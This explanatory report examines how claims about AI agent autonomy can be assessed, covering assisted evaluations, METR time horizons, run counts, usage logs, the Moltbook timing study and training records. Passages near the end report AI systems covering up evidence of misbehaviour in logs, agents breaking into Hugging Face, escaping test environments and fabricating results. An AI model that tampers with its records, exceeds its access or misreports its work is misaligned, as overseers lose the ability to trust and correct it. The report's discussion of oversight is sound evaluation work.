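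The procedure also can't distinguish an agent that is unable to work alone from one that isn't permitted to. Two refund agents could both fail the unaided round and pass once a clerk approves payments. The first decides 99% of cases correctly, but the shop's payment tool releases no money until a clerk confirms. The second can pay without approval but often picks the wrong sum, and corrects it only when a clerk rejects the payment. Both are Level 4. If the shop removed the clerks and unlocked the payment tool, the first agent would do well and the second would lose the shop money.

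An assessor with access to the settings can tell whether an agent failed for lack of permission or lack of ability by running the unaided round twice, once with the agent as sold and once with the approval requirement switched off. The difference between the two scores is due to permission, and any remaining shortfall is due to ability. An assessor limited to the public interface can see that no refund arrived but not why.

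Another problem arises with an agent that asks for help it doesn't need. Feng and colleagues say that an evaluation should measure how much involvement an agent requests, but their rounds measure how much it needs. An agent might message a clerk about every case, wait ten minutes, and then make the right decision whether or not anyone replies. It would pass the unaided round and earn Level 5, although in daily use it would interrupt the clerk all day.

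Other measures avoid parts of this problem. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) plots the share of tasks an agent completes against the number of human approvals allowed, starting at zero, instead of using fixed levels. It counts an approval only when a written security policy doesn't already allow the action. A buyer can see from this curve how much of clerks' time the agent would take, but the method assumes that the human always approves, so it doesn't account for clerks catching wrong payments.

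*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a language model to score each finished job for autonomy on a five-point scale. The scoring model is instructed not to penalise an agent for asking about something it couldn't have known, such as a missing order number, and to lower the score only for unnecessary steering by the user. Assisted evaluation would benefit from the same distinction. But the lowest point on the scale is "Did Not Complete", so the score reflects ability as well as independence.

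The choice of test tasks can also bias the result. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, excludes any scenario that an agent could complete identically without a person. That rule makes sense for studying cooperation, but an assessor who used the scenarios to grade autonomy would be omitting the tasks that could show an agent doesn't need a person.

Assisted evaluation is still the best available way to measure how much help a buyer must provide to get acceptable work. An assessor should report that amount along with the threshold for acceptable work and the helper's role, and should separately check what the agent's design permits.

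### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Journalists and forecasters cite it more than any other measure of AI agents, and they often mistake it for a measure of independence.

METR first has people with the relevant skills do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes. The original set ranged from single steps that take a few seconds to research problems on which experts had eight hours. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this method assumes a task that takes a person an hour is harder than one that takes a minute. METR then has a model attempt the tasks, calculates its success rate on each, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve in which success falls as human time rises.

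If t is the time a task takes a person, the curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the formula gives 0.8, which is h divided by 4^(1/b).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the 50% and 80% horizons from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The newer model's horizon is nearly two and a half times as long at 50%, but only about 40% longer at 80%. The choice of success rate therefore matters here as much as it does in an assisted evaluation. Extending the fitted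 curve for Opus 4.6 to the 98% that the refund shop promised gives a horizon of about one minute. The curve is unreliable that far out, but a buyer still shouldn't read "12 hours" as the length of work she can safely hand over.

Hours of human time aren't an even scale of difficulty either. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty barely changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. A model therefore gets from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Wang and colleagues object more fundamentally that human time reflects the testers' ability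 as well as the task's difficulty.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do. No one helps any model during METR's runs, so a longer horizon can't show that a model needs fewer people. In effect, METR runs only the first, unaided round of an assisted evaluation and repeats it with tasks of many lengths. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, and the model may finish them much sooner.

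Task difficulty can be a poor guide to how independently an agent works. If a clerk needs four minutes for a refund, the refund agent could process refunds unsupervised all year and never do a task that takes a person longer than that. A programming agent built on a model with a 12-hour horizon may stop for approval before every command. The horizon is still useful evidence against some claims, because a seller can't credibly promise unattended work on day-long tasks when the model fails most tasks that take a person an hour.

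METR's tasks also differ from most jobs in ways that make it easier for an AI to work alone. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task automatically, no task involves other autonomous agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes. By contrast, a refund agent that pays the wrong customer may not get the money back.

The task suite has also become too easy to measure the most capable models reliably. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which left METR with little basis for an upper limit on its estimate. The 95% interval around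 the 12-hour estimate ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses than measurements. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

In November 2026, METR extended the suite with tasks that would take people far longer and with more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises press coverage of the results, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that calls for judgement. METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. In METR's own post on the update,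 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks raise the limit of what the suite can measure, but timing people on them is expensive, and judgement is hard to score. The refund cases that clerks find hardest, such as whether to bend the policy for a loyal customer, also call for judgement.

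Agents succeed less often in real work than a long time horizon might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. These estimates are OpenAI's own and cover different models and tasks from METR's, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. They do suggest that an assessor can't predict from a task's length alone whether an agent will finish it without help.

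### How many runs a claim needs

Every method in this section estimates a rate from a limited number of runs. The calculation behind the 149 correct decisions for a 98% claim also works for interventions. If an assessor sees no interventions in n independent runs, the highest intervention rate, p, that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, that rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

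| Runs without an intervention | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 26 in 100 |
| 100 | About 3 in 100 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Ten flawless demonstrations are therefore compatible with an agent that needs help a quarter of the time.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. People in the United States died in road crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars' death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death, which is 3 divided by that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.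 To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

Interventions are far more common than deaths, so an assessor can often check an autonomy claim in days. Checking becomes difficult again when a seller claims that people step in very rarely. To support a claimed rate of 1 intervention in 100,000 runs, an assessor would have to observe about 300,000 runs with no interventions.

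The upper bound rises with each intervention, to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two. The refund shop claimed that clerks handle at most 5% of requests. If an assessor sends 200 requests and clerks handle four of them, the upper bound is about 4.6%, and the test confirms the claim. If they handle five, the bound is about 5.3%, and the test doesn't confirm the claim, even though clerks handled only 2.5% of the requests.

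Assisted evaluation has the same weakness. If the invented scores came from 100 requests, the 84% with consultation has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the agent's true rate could easily be below the 80% threshold. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 320 requests. Chance can also raise the grade when samples are small. An agent with a true unaided success rate of 78% has about a 44% chance of getting at least 40 of 50 tasks right, which would earn it Level 5 at an 80% threshold.

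These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's future work. A hundred requests that differ only in the customer's name provide little more evidence than one, and the count must start again if the model changes. The calculations also assume that the assessor sees every run. If an agent needs help in 2% of cases, a series of 149 runs has about a 5% chance of needing no intervention, but a seller who repeats the series twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean series to publish. Only someone with access to the seller's test records would know about the other series.

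Evaluators with more access to a system can need fewer test runs. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers can estimate its performance more accurately than by sampling answers. This works best for short answers. An agent that looks up orders, writes to customers and sends money takes different steps each time, so the tester still has to run it.

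An assisted evaluation takes a helper's time as well as the time needed for the runs. If a clerk spent 15 minutes on each of 320 requests in each of two assisted rounds, the work would take 160 hours, or 20 working days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations of AI models, also gives 20 working days as the minimum an evaluator often needs, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release, but received four.

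## Reading the records of training and use

A refund agent may match its design and pass its tests without its maker knowing how much help it gets from people once shops are using it. Some researchers therefore treat a system's autonomy level as a property of its deployment. They assess it from the operational record, the logs of what the system did and when people stepped in.

The definition of autonomy supports reading records of use, because it refers to human involvement in a stated setting, and only the real setting contains the people who will be involved. If one shop supervises the refund agent more closely than another, only the shops' records show it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) likewise treats autonomy as a product of the model, the user and the software around them, and concludes that tests before release can't fully describe it.

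A busy shop also produces far more runs than a tester can. At 1,000 requests a day, it logs 300,000 in ten months, enough to check even a claim of one intervention in 100,000. Its customers write the requests, so no assessor can skew the result by choosing easy ones. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which examined 8,600 transcripts of real coding work, points out that records of ordinary use also avoid the problem of a system behaving differently because it recognises a test.

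SAE International's argument about the driver still counts against this view. The driver needs to know before the trip whether to watch the road, but a record is available only afterwards. Supporters can answer that the maker's claim serves as a forecast until the records come in. The first customers then bear the risk that the forecast is wrong, and later customers have to rely on records from other shops, whose clerks may work differently from their own.

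### Counting disengagements in California

Companies that test automated cars on California's public roads have filed annual disengagement reports with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles since the mid-2010s. A disengagement is a switch out of automated driving, and a company has to count one when the technology fails or when safety requires the test driver to take control immediately. The company also reports the cause and type of road for each disengagement, and the miles its cars drove in automated mode. Journalists used to rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

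The ranking doesn't work, because each company decides which takeovers were necessary for safety. For example, Apple reported roughly one disengagement per mile for 2018. From July it also kept a separate count of "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and reported about one per 2,000 miles.

Roads make a similar difference. Suppose two companies have identical cars that need a takeover once in 20,000 miles on freeways and once in 1,000 miles in cities. One company drives 80,000 freeway miles and 20,000 city miles, and reports 24 disengagements, or one per 4,170 miles. The other drives 20,000 freeway miles and 80,000 city miles, and reports 81, or one per 1,230 miles. The first company's cars look more than three times as good. A company that tells its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will also look worse than one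 that tells them to wait, even though taking over early is safer.

The count also leaves out much of the human help. A car that stops and asks a remote worker which lane to use hasn't left automated mode, so the exchange doesn't count as a disengagement. Companies have to report disengagements only during testing, so a car's disengagements drop out of the reports once it enters commercial service under a deployment permit, just as it starts to matter to the public. Companies that test a feature as Level 2 don't file reports.

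A disengagement rate can still be useful for tracking one company over time if its roads, its instructions to drivers and its counting rule stay the same. In April 2025 the department proposed replacing the disengagement count with reports of system failures that affect the driving task and of events such as stranded vehicles and hard braking. Regulators would get a better record of safety, because these events depend less on how cautious a test driver is, but they would learn less about how much a car relies on people.

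### Turn lengths, approvals and interruptions

Software agents leave more detailed records than cars do. Anthropic can see whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic measured turns, each running from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses a software vendor's own data on Claude Code, describes the same pattern outside Anthropic, with very short sessions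 on average and the top 0.1% of agents running for more than an hour.

Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn without needing more help, as does an agent that splits the work among several copies of itself. A refund agent that takes 20 seconds per request will never have a long turn, even if it works all year without a clerk's help.

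Approvals and interruptions are closer to what an assessor wants to know, since both are human acts. Claude Code asks for approval before every file change and command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

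Whether the experienced users gave the agent more autonomy depends on what an assessor counts. Counting only interruptions would make it look as if they gave it less, but approvals are also interventions, and there are many more of them. Another Anthropic study of usage records found that each prompt sets off about ten actions on average. In 100 turns, a user who approves every action might therefore click up to 1,000 times and interrupt five times, while one who approves none might interrupt nine times. Total human involvement falls steeply, and what remains is more likely to change the work. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

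That reading is plausible, but the records can't establish it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that new users approve each action partly because the product requires it by default. The log also doesn't show whether anyone was watching during a turn without interruptions.

Records also show when and why an agent stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for the agent's stops. The agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a request in 13%, to get a password or other access in 12%, and to seek approval in 11%. Nearly a quarter of the stops therefore came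 from limits on what the agent was allowed to do. A record that gives the reason for each stop separates these cases from failures of ability, while a test score would have combined the two.

The division of work also depends on which decisions the assessor counts. According to Anthropic's other study, people make about 70% of the planning decisions in coding sessions and about 20% of the decisions on how to carry out the plan. The same session could qualify as highly autonomous or closely directed if the claim is unclear about whether planning is part of the task.

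### Ability and latitude

Anthropic argues that people give its models less autonomy than the models can handle, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Its first piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly, with no jump when a new model came out, so something other than ability must have driven part of the growth. The second is that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled among Anthropic's own staff between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

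This suggests that existing models can work for longer than most users let them, and that as users gain experience, they give the models more latitude. It doesn't show that users are too cautious. Claude judged which staff tasks were hard and which succeeded, and Anthropic's staff know the product better than most customers do. Anthropic also sells the agent, and benefits if customers conclude they should supervise it less.

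Anthropic contrasts its figures with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable because METR's figure is the time a person would need for the tasks. The difference also isn't necessarily wasted ability, because the model fails half of its tasks at that horizon, and a programmer doing important work may reasonably check it more often.

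A record can show a low level of autonomy for two reasons. The refund shop may send every payment above $20 to a clerk because the agent makes mistakes, or because the owner has never changed the setting. The record alone seldom shows which, but the clerks' decisions help. If they approve 2,000 payments in a row without changing any, either the agent is ready for more autonomy or the clerks have stopped reading. The shop can test whether they are reading by adding a few deliberately wrong payments to the queue.

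### What the provider of the model cannot see

Most companies that build agents on Claude send requests to Anthropic from their own software. Anthropic sees each tool call (a single use of a tool, such as a payment service) and the instructions and messages that came with it, but it can't reliably link separate calls into one session. For this traffic, it had Claude classify each call in a random sample of 998,481.

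Claude judged that 73% of the calls had some human involvement, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% were irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls.

The 73% could be too high or too low. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it had found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. A customer's message in the transcript can look like supervision when the agent is only sorting it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But it also says that its customers may have people review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it. For example, the refund agent's payment call could show no sign of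 a person, even if a clerk checks the payment the next morning.

The sample also gives more weight to agents that make more calls. A coding session with 200 calls counts as much as 50 refunds of four calls each, so the 73% doesn't mean that 73% of agents or customers keep a person involved. Anthropic often can't tell whether an action was real. It believes many of the riskiest calls were security tests, and it doesn't know whether the cryptocurrency trades that agents ordered took place.

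No single company holds all the records. To check the refund shop's claim that no one else acts on a request before or after payment, an assessor would need the model provider's tool calls, the clerks' queue from the help-desk software and the list of reversals from the payment company. An intervention may appear in only one of these. The assessor should get each record directly from the company that produces it, because a seller can withhold its own records. US prosecutors allege that the founder of the shopping app Nate restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed how little of the app's work was automated.

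Even a complete log can be misleading about who approved an action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a software classifier reviews each call in place of the user. An entry marked "approved" might therefore mean that a person read the request, that a person clicked without reading it, or that no person was there. The software developer Simon Willison prefers auto mode to constant questions because he thinks people who have to click "OK" every few steps tire of checking and often approve requests without reading them. A useful log would record who or what approved each action and how long the decision took.

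The system under review may also be able to alter its own record. On 6 October 2026 METR warned that AI systems are beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their logging and monitoring tools as security-critical systems. When a log is used to check an autonomy claim, the simplest precaution is to keep it where the agent has no permission to write.

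### Inferring human involvement from timing

An outsider without logs can try to infer human involvement from public traces. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried this with Moltbook, a Reddit-style site meant only for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion and threatening humanity, and the press reported this as spontaneous machine behaviour. Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts over fourteen days.

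Li's method relies on how OpenClaw, the open-source framework that runs the agents, schedules them. It wakes an agent at set intervals, which on Moltbook are at least four hours long. The agent reads the site, decides whether to post and goes dormant again. Li reasons that an agent left alone will post at regular intervals, and that a person prompting it will make the timing irregular.

Li measures the regularity of an account's posting by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. Suppose one account posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the squared deviations from it average 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 0.71 hours and the coefficient is 0.71 / 4, or about 0.18. Another account posts at intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the squared deviations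 average 33.4, so the standard deviation is about 5.8 hours and the coefficient is about 1.44. Li would call the first account autonomous and the second human-influenced.

He needed at least five posts per account, which most accounts didn't have. The table adds the share of all accounts to his figures.

| Li's reading | Coefficient | Accounts | Share of classified accounts | Share of all accounts |
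|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Below 0.5 | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced | Above 1.0 | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Not classified | Fewer than five posts | 46,094 | n/a | 82.4% |

The finding that most agents were under human influence is based on fewer than one in ten accounts. Accounts that posted once or twice and stopped may well differ from the rest.

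Li also traced six viral themes to the first account that posted on each, and reports that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three of those accounts had irregular timing and one fell in the ambiguous range. He couldn't classify the other two by timing, so they aren't evidence either way.

#### The shutdown as a test

Li doesn't know the true status of any account, so he uses an accidental shutdown to validate the method. On 31 January a security breach forced Moltbook offline, and when it came back on 3 February every agent needed new credentials. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, although the times he reports are about 68 hours apart. He argues that people who were actively running their agents would reconnect them first. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

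The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 36.9% doesn't match the 54.8% of classified accounts that Li calls human-influenced. Using 54.8% instead shrinks the difference from 51 points to 33. Li also explains the restart in two incompatible ways. In one passage, human-run agents return first because their owners notice the outage. In another, regular agents resume first because they need no manual reconfiguration, and Li uses this to explain why 47.9% of accounts looked autonomous between 3 and 6 February. The restart can't validate the method, because either order of return would count as support for it.

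The shutdown may even have produced the irregularity that Li measured. He describes removing only intervals shorter than a second, which would leave the outage in the data as one very long interval. An agent that posted exactly every four hours from four days before the shutdown until a week after it would have 66 intervals of four hours and one of 68, giving a coefficient of about 1.6. Even with an outage of 44 hours, the coefficient would be about 1.06. Either way, the method would label a perfectly regular agent human-influenced. Accounts that returned quickly and had posted before the breach all have this gap in their history, so it could explain part of the 87.7%.

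#### What regular timing shows

An agent's posting can also be irregular because the agent decides at each waking whether to post, as OpenClaw agents do. If an agent posts with probability p each time, independently, the coefficient of variation of its posting intervals is the square root of 1 − p. An agent that posts at half of its wakings has a coefficient of about 0.71, which is in the ambiguous range. Only agents that post at more than three-quarters of their wakings would count as autonomous, so the method is more likely to classify agents as autonomous if they post almost regardless of what they read.

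Accounts that post at regular intervals may not be following the agent's schedule. The accounts Li calls autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about once every two hours, but the framework wakes agents on Moltbook at most once every four hours. Many of these accounts must have been running on some other timer.

Elsewhere in the paper, Li himself treats mechanical timing as a sign of human control. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments in the first part of the period, and when two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li reasonably infers that one person was running a script. But this means that regular timing is evidence of automation, not of whether an AI model or a person decided what to post. Li accepts that an operator could imitate regular timing by scheduling prompts, but thinks the effort would discourage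 it. However, any computer can run a scheduled command, so a seller who wanted to pass the test could do so in minutes.

Li also scored posts for signs such as promotional language and classified the owners' Twitter accounts by their followers and names. Either signal might have supported the timing, but neither was meaningfully associated with it. Both scored 0.04 on Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. Li concludes that the signals capture different kinds of human influence. They might, but the result is equally compatible with one or more of them capturing no human influence at all. Telling which is true would require testing the signals on accounts whose operation the researcher already knows.

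The timing of posts alone can't show how autonomous an agent on Moltbook is. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out that people write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, and calls the result "delegated agency". An agent that posts a manifesto every four hours with nobody present may be following its owner's instruction. The report also records bursts of about 5,000 posts in one minute and notes that people can post through agent accounts. Three months after the site's launch, Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, still couldn't verify that all of its accounts were non-human.

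Li's general idea may work better where an assessor knows the schedule and the operator has no reason to fake it. If the refund agent normally answers in 20 seconds at any hour, but its hardest cases take 40 minutes and never finish at night, the assessor has good reason to ask whether people are working on them.

### What training and update histories show

Operational records describe what a system did. A learning record, the history of how developers trained, tuned and updated the system, can show whether its test results can be trusted and whether they still apply.

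The clearest use of tuning data is to detect whether a system has already practiced on the test. Suppose an assessor tests the refund agent on 500 requests, and the developer has already tuned it on 300 of them with the correct decisions attached. If the agent gets all 300 right and 82% of the others, it scores 92.8%. The assessor can't distinguish this from real skill by looking at the agent's answers, but can find the 300 requests in the tuning data, discard them, and report 82%.

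The update history shows when the system in use began to differ from the one tested. An assessor can use the dates to compare the rate at which clerks intervened before and after each change, such as a switch to a new model.

Training can also change the level of autonomy directly. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. If a later version received less of this training, the refund agent would send fewer cases to clerks, but an inspector would find no change in the shop's code, tools or settings. An assessor who read the learning record would at least know to test again.

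A learning record can undermine a claim about autonomy, or show that it is out of date, but it can't establish one. Most importantly, nobody can yet predict from a model's training how often it will ask for help in a particular shop. A search that finds no test requests in the data also doesn't prove that the system never practised on them, because a developer may have reworded them or used examples that another model wrote after seeing them. The developer keeps the record and can leave things out.

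### Approving changes in advance

If every update voids an approval, developers who update a system often must keep reapplying or stop improving it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets developers get planned changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the agency to approve such plans, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on them for devices that use AI.

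The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, the plan for software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner, name the test data, and set a minimum share of strokes that the new version must detect. The manufacturer can release the retrained version without a new application if it meets that minimum; otherwise, the old version stays in use. The changes cannot alter the device's intended use.

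An autonomy certificate could work the same way, which would spare developers some of the repeat certifications that Feng and colleagues propose. With a plan, the refund shop could agree in advance that it may replace the model if the new one decides at least 98% of a fresh set of requests correctly and sends no more than 5% to clerks. Letting the agent pay without a clerk's confirmation would fall outside the plan and need a new certificate.

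This only works if somebody records the changes honestly and runs the agreed tests on requests the new version hasn't seen. It also assumes the developer knows about each change. A shop that rents its model from another company may learn of an update only when its agent starts behaving differently, so the plan would have to bind the model's provider too.

### Outside readers of training records

Few outsiders have had access to the training records of the most capable models, and the pressure to open them has come more from safety incidents than from disputes over autonomy. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 28 July METR proposed outside investigations of such cases. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review them, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had by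 then recorded 44 cases in which leading developers' agents did things their users didn't want, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. A log can show what an agent did, but investigators need the training data to find out whether its training had rewarded similar behaviour.

Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access in October 2026. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to saved versions of models from different stages of training, relevant training data and records of the developers' interventions in training. One of the claims it will examine is that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.

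These assessors will see far more than any test can show them, but they won't see everything, and they can't publish all of what they do see. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a company of Anthropic's size and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

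Companies have a real reason for some of this secrecy. After METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that its heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details could help others speed up too. An assessor of the refund agent could manage with only the date of each update, a description of what changed, and a search of the tuning data for the test requests, none of which would help a competitor build a better model.

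## The case for one scale in every sector

An assessor who gathers design documents, test results and usage records to check a claim about autonomy still has to know what the claimed level means. Supporters of a single scale argue that a level can mean the same thing everywhere, because autonomy concerns how a system and people divide work, and every sector has both work and people. On this view, hospitals and shops can use the same levels even though they may disagree about how high a level is wise.

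### Ten levels for one decision

A scale that researchers now apply to many kinds of machine began with undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control these vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Sheridan and Verplank thought nobody could yet build a fully autonomous machine for such demanding work, and proposed levels of automation as a way to get some of the benefits of full autonomy.

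Their ten levels divide a single decision between a person and a computer. The table gives the shortened version that most later writers use, and applies it to one request in the online shop.

| Level | The computer's part | Example in the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A clerk decides and pays |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows "pay in full", "pay part", "replace" and "refuse" |
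| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows "pay in full" and "replace" |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends paying in full |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The agent pays when a clerk clicks "confirm" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The agent pays after ten minutes unless a clerk objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The agent pays and sends a clerk a note |
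| 8 | Acts, and informs a person if asked | The agent pays and answers if a clerk asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person if it decides to | The agent pays and reports only the cases it selects |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring people | The agent pays and reports nothing |

Nothing in the middle column refers to the sea. Sheridan and Verplank's original three-page table broke each decision into functions, such as requesting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling someone about it, and assigned each function to the human or the computer. An engineer in any sector could divide decisions this way. The scale also makes distinctions that the driving levels don't, such as between a suggestion and a veto.

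Johnson and colleagues point out that the scale's original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Researchers later applied it to whole systems, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. A supporter of a single scale can accept the limit and grade a job one decision at a time. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, partly did this by separating four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The refund agent might be at Level 10 for looking up orders and Level 5 for sending money.

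Engineers from different sectors have used one scale for these four functions. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2019 survey of people who built autonomous systems, which used a version of the scale reduced to four levels to suit all their fields. Of the respondents who named their industry, 40% worked in space, 16% in aviation, 13% in the military and 9% in the car industry. Respondents graded 50 components and rated between 50% and 67% of them fully autonomous, depending on the function. Deciding relied most on people.

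The survey shows that engineers in several sectors can fill in the same form, but not that "full autonomy" meant the same thing to a spacecraft engineer and a car engineer. Each respondent graded their own system, and nobody checked the grades against a common case. The researchers say there is no universal framework for autonomy levels across domains.

### Three axes for unmanned systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the most detailed attempt to build a common scale. In 2003 it brought together more than 20 military and civilian government organisations that worked with unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submarines. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) sets out the result after 17 workshops. The armed forces needed the scale because their users had struggled for years to find a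 common way to state how much autonomy they required from a machine.

ALFUS rates a system on three axes, including human independence and mission complexity. Human independence covers the share of the mission that operators spend interacting with the system, how much of the plan people make in advance, and how detailed their instructions are, from "carry out this mission" to commands for individual motors. Mission complexity covers the number of subtasks and how much the system must collaborate with others and replan.

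Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles, interference and similar difficulties. The working group's central measure of it is the solution ratio, the number of moves a robot could make divided by the number that would serve its task. In an open field every direction works, so the ratio is 1. If a robot in a collapsed building can move in eight directions and only two of them work, the ratio is 4. If none work, it is infinite. A railway and a tunnel through rubble both have a ratio of 1 because each offers only one way forward, so the group proposed a separate rating for how difficult that way is.

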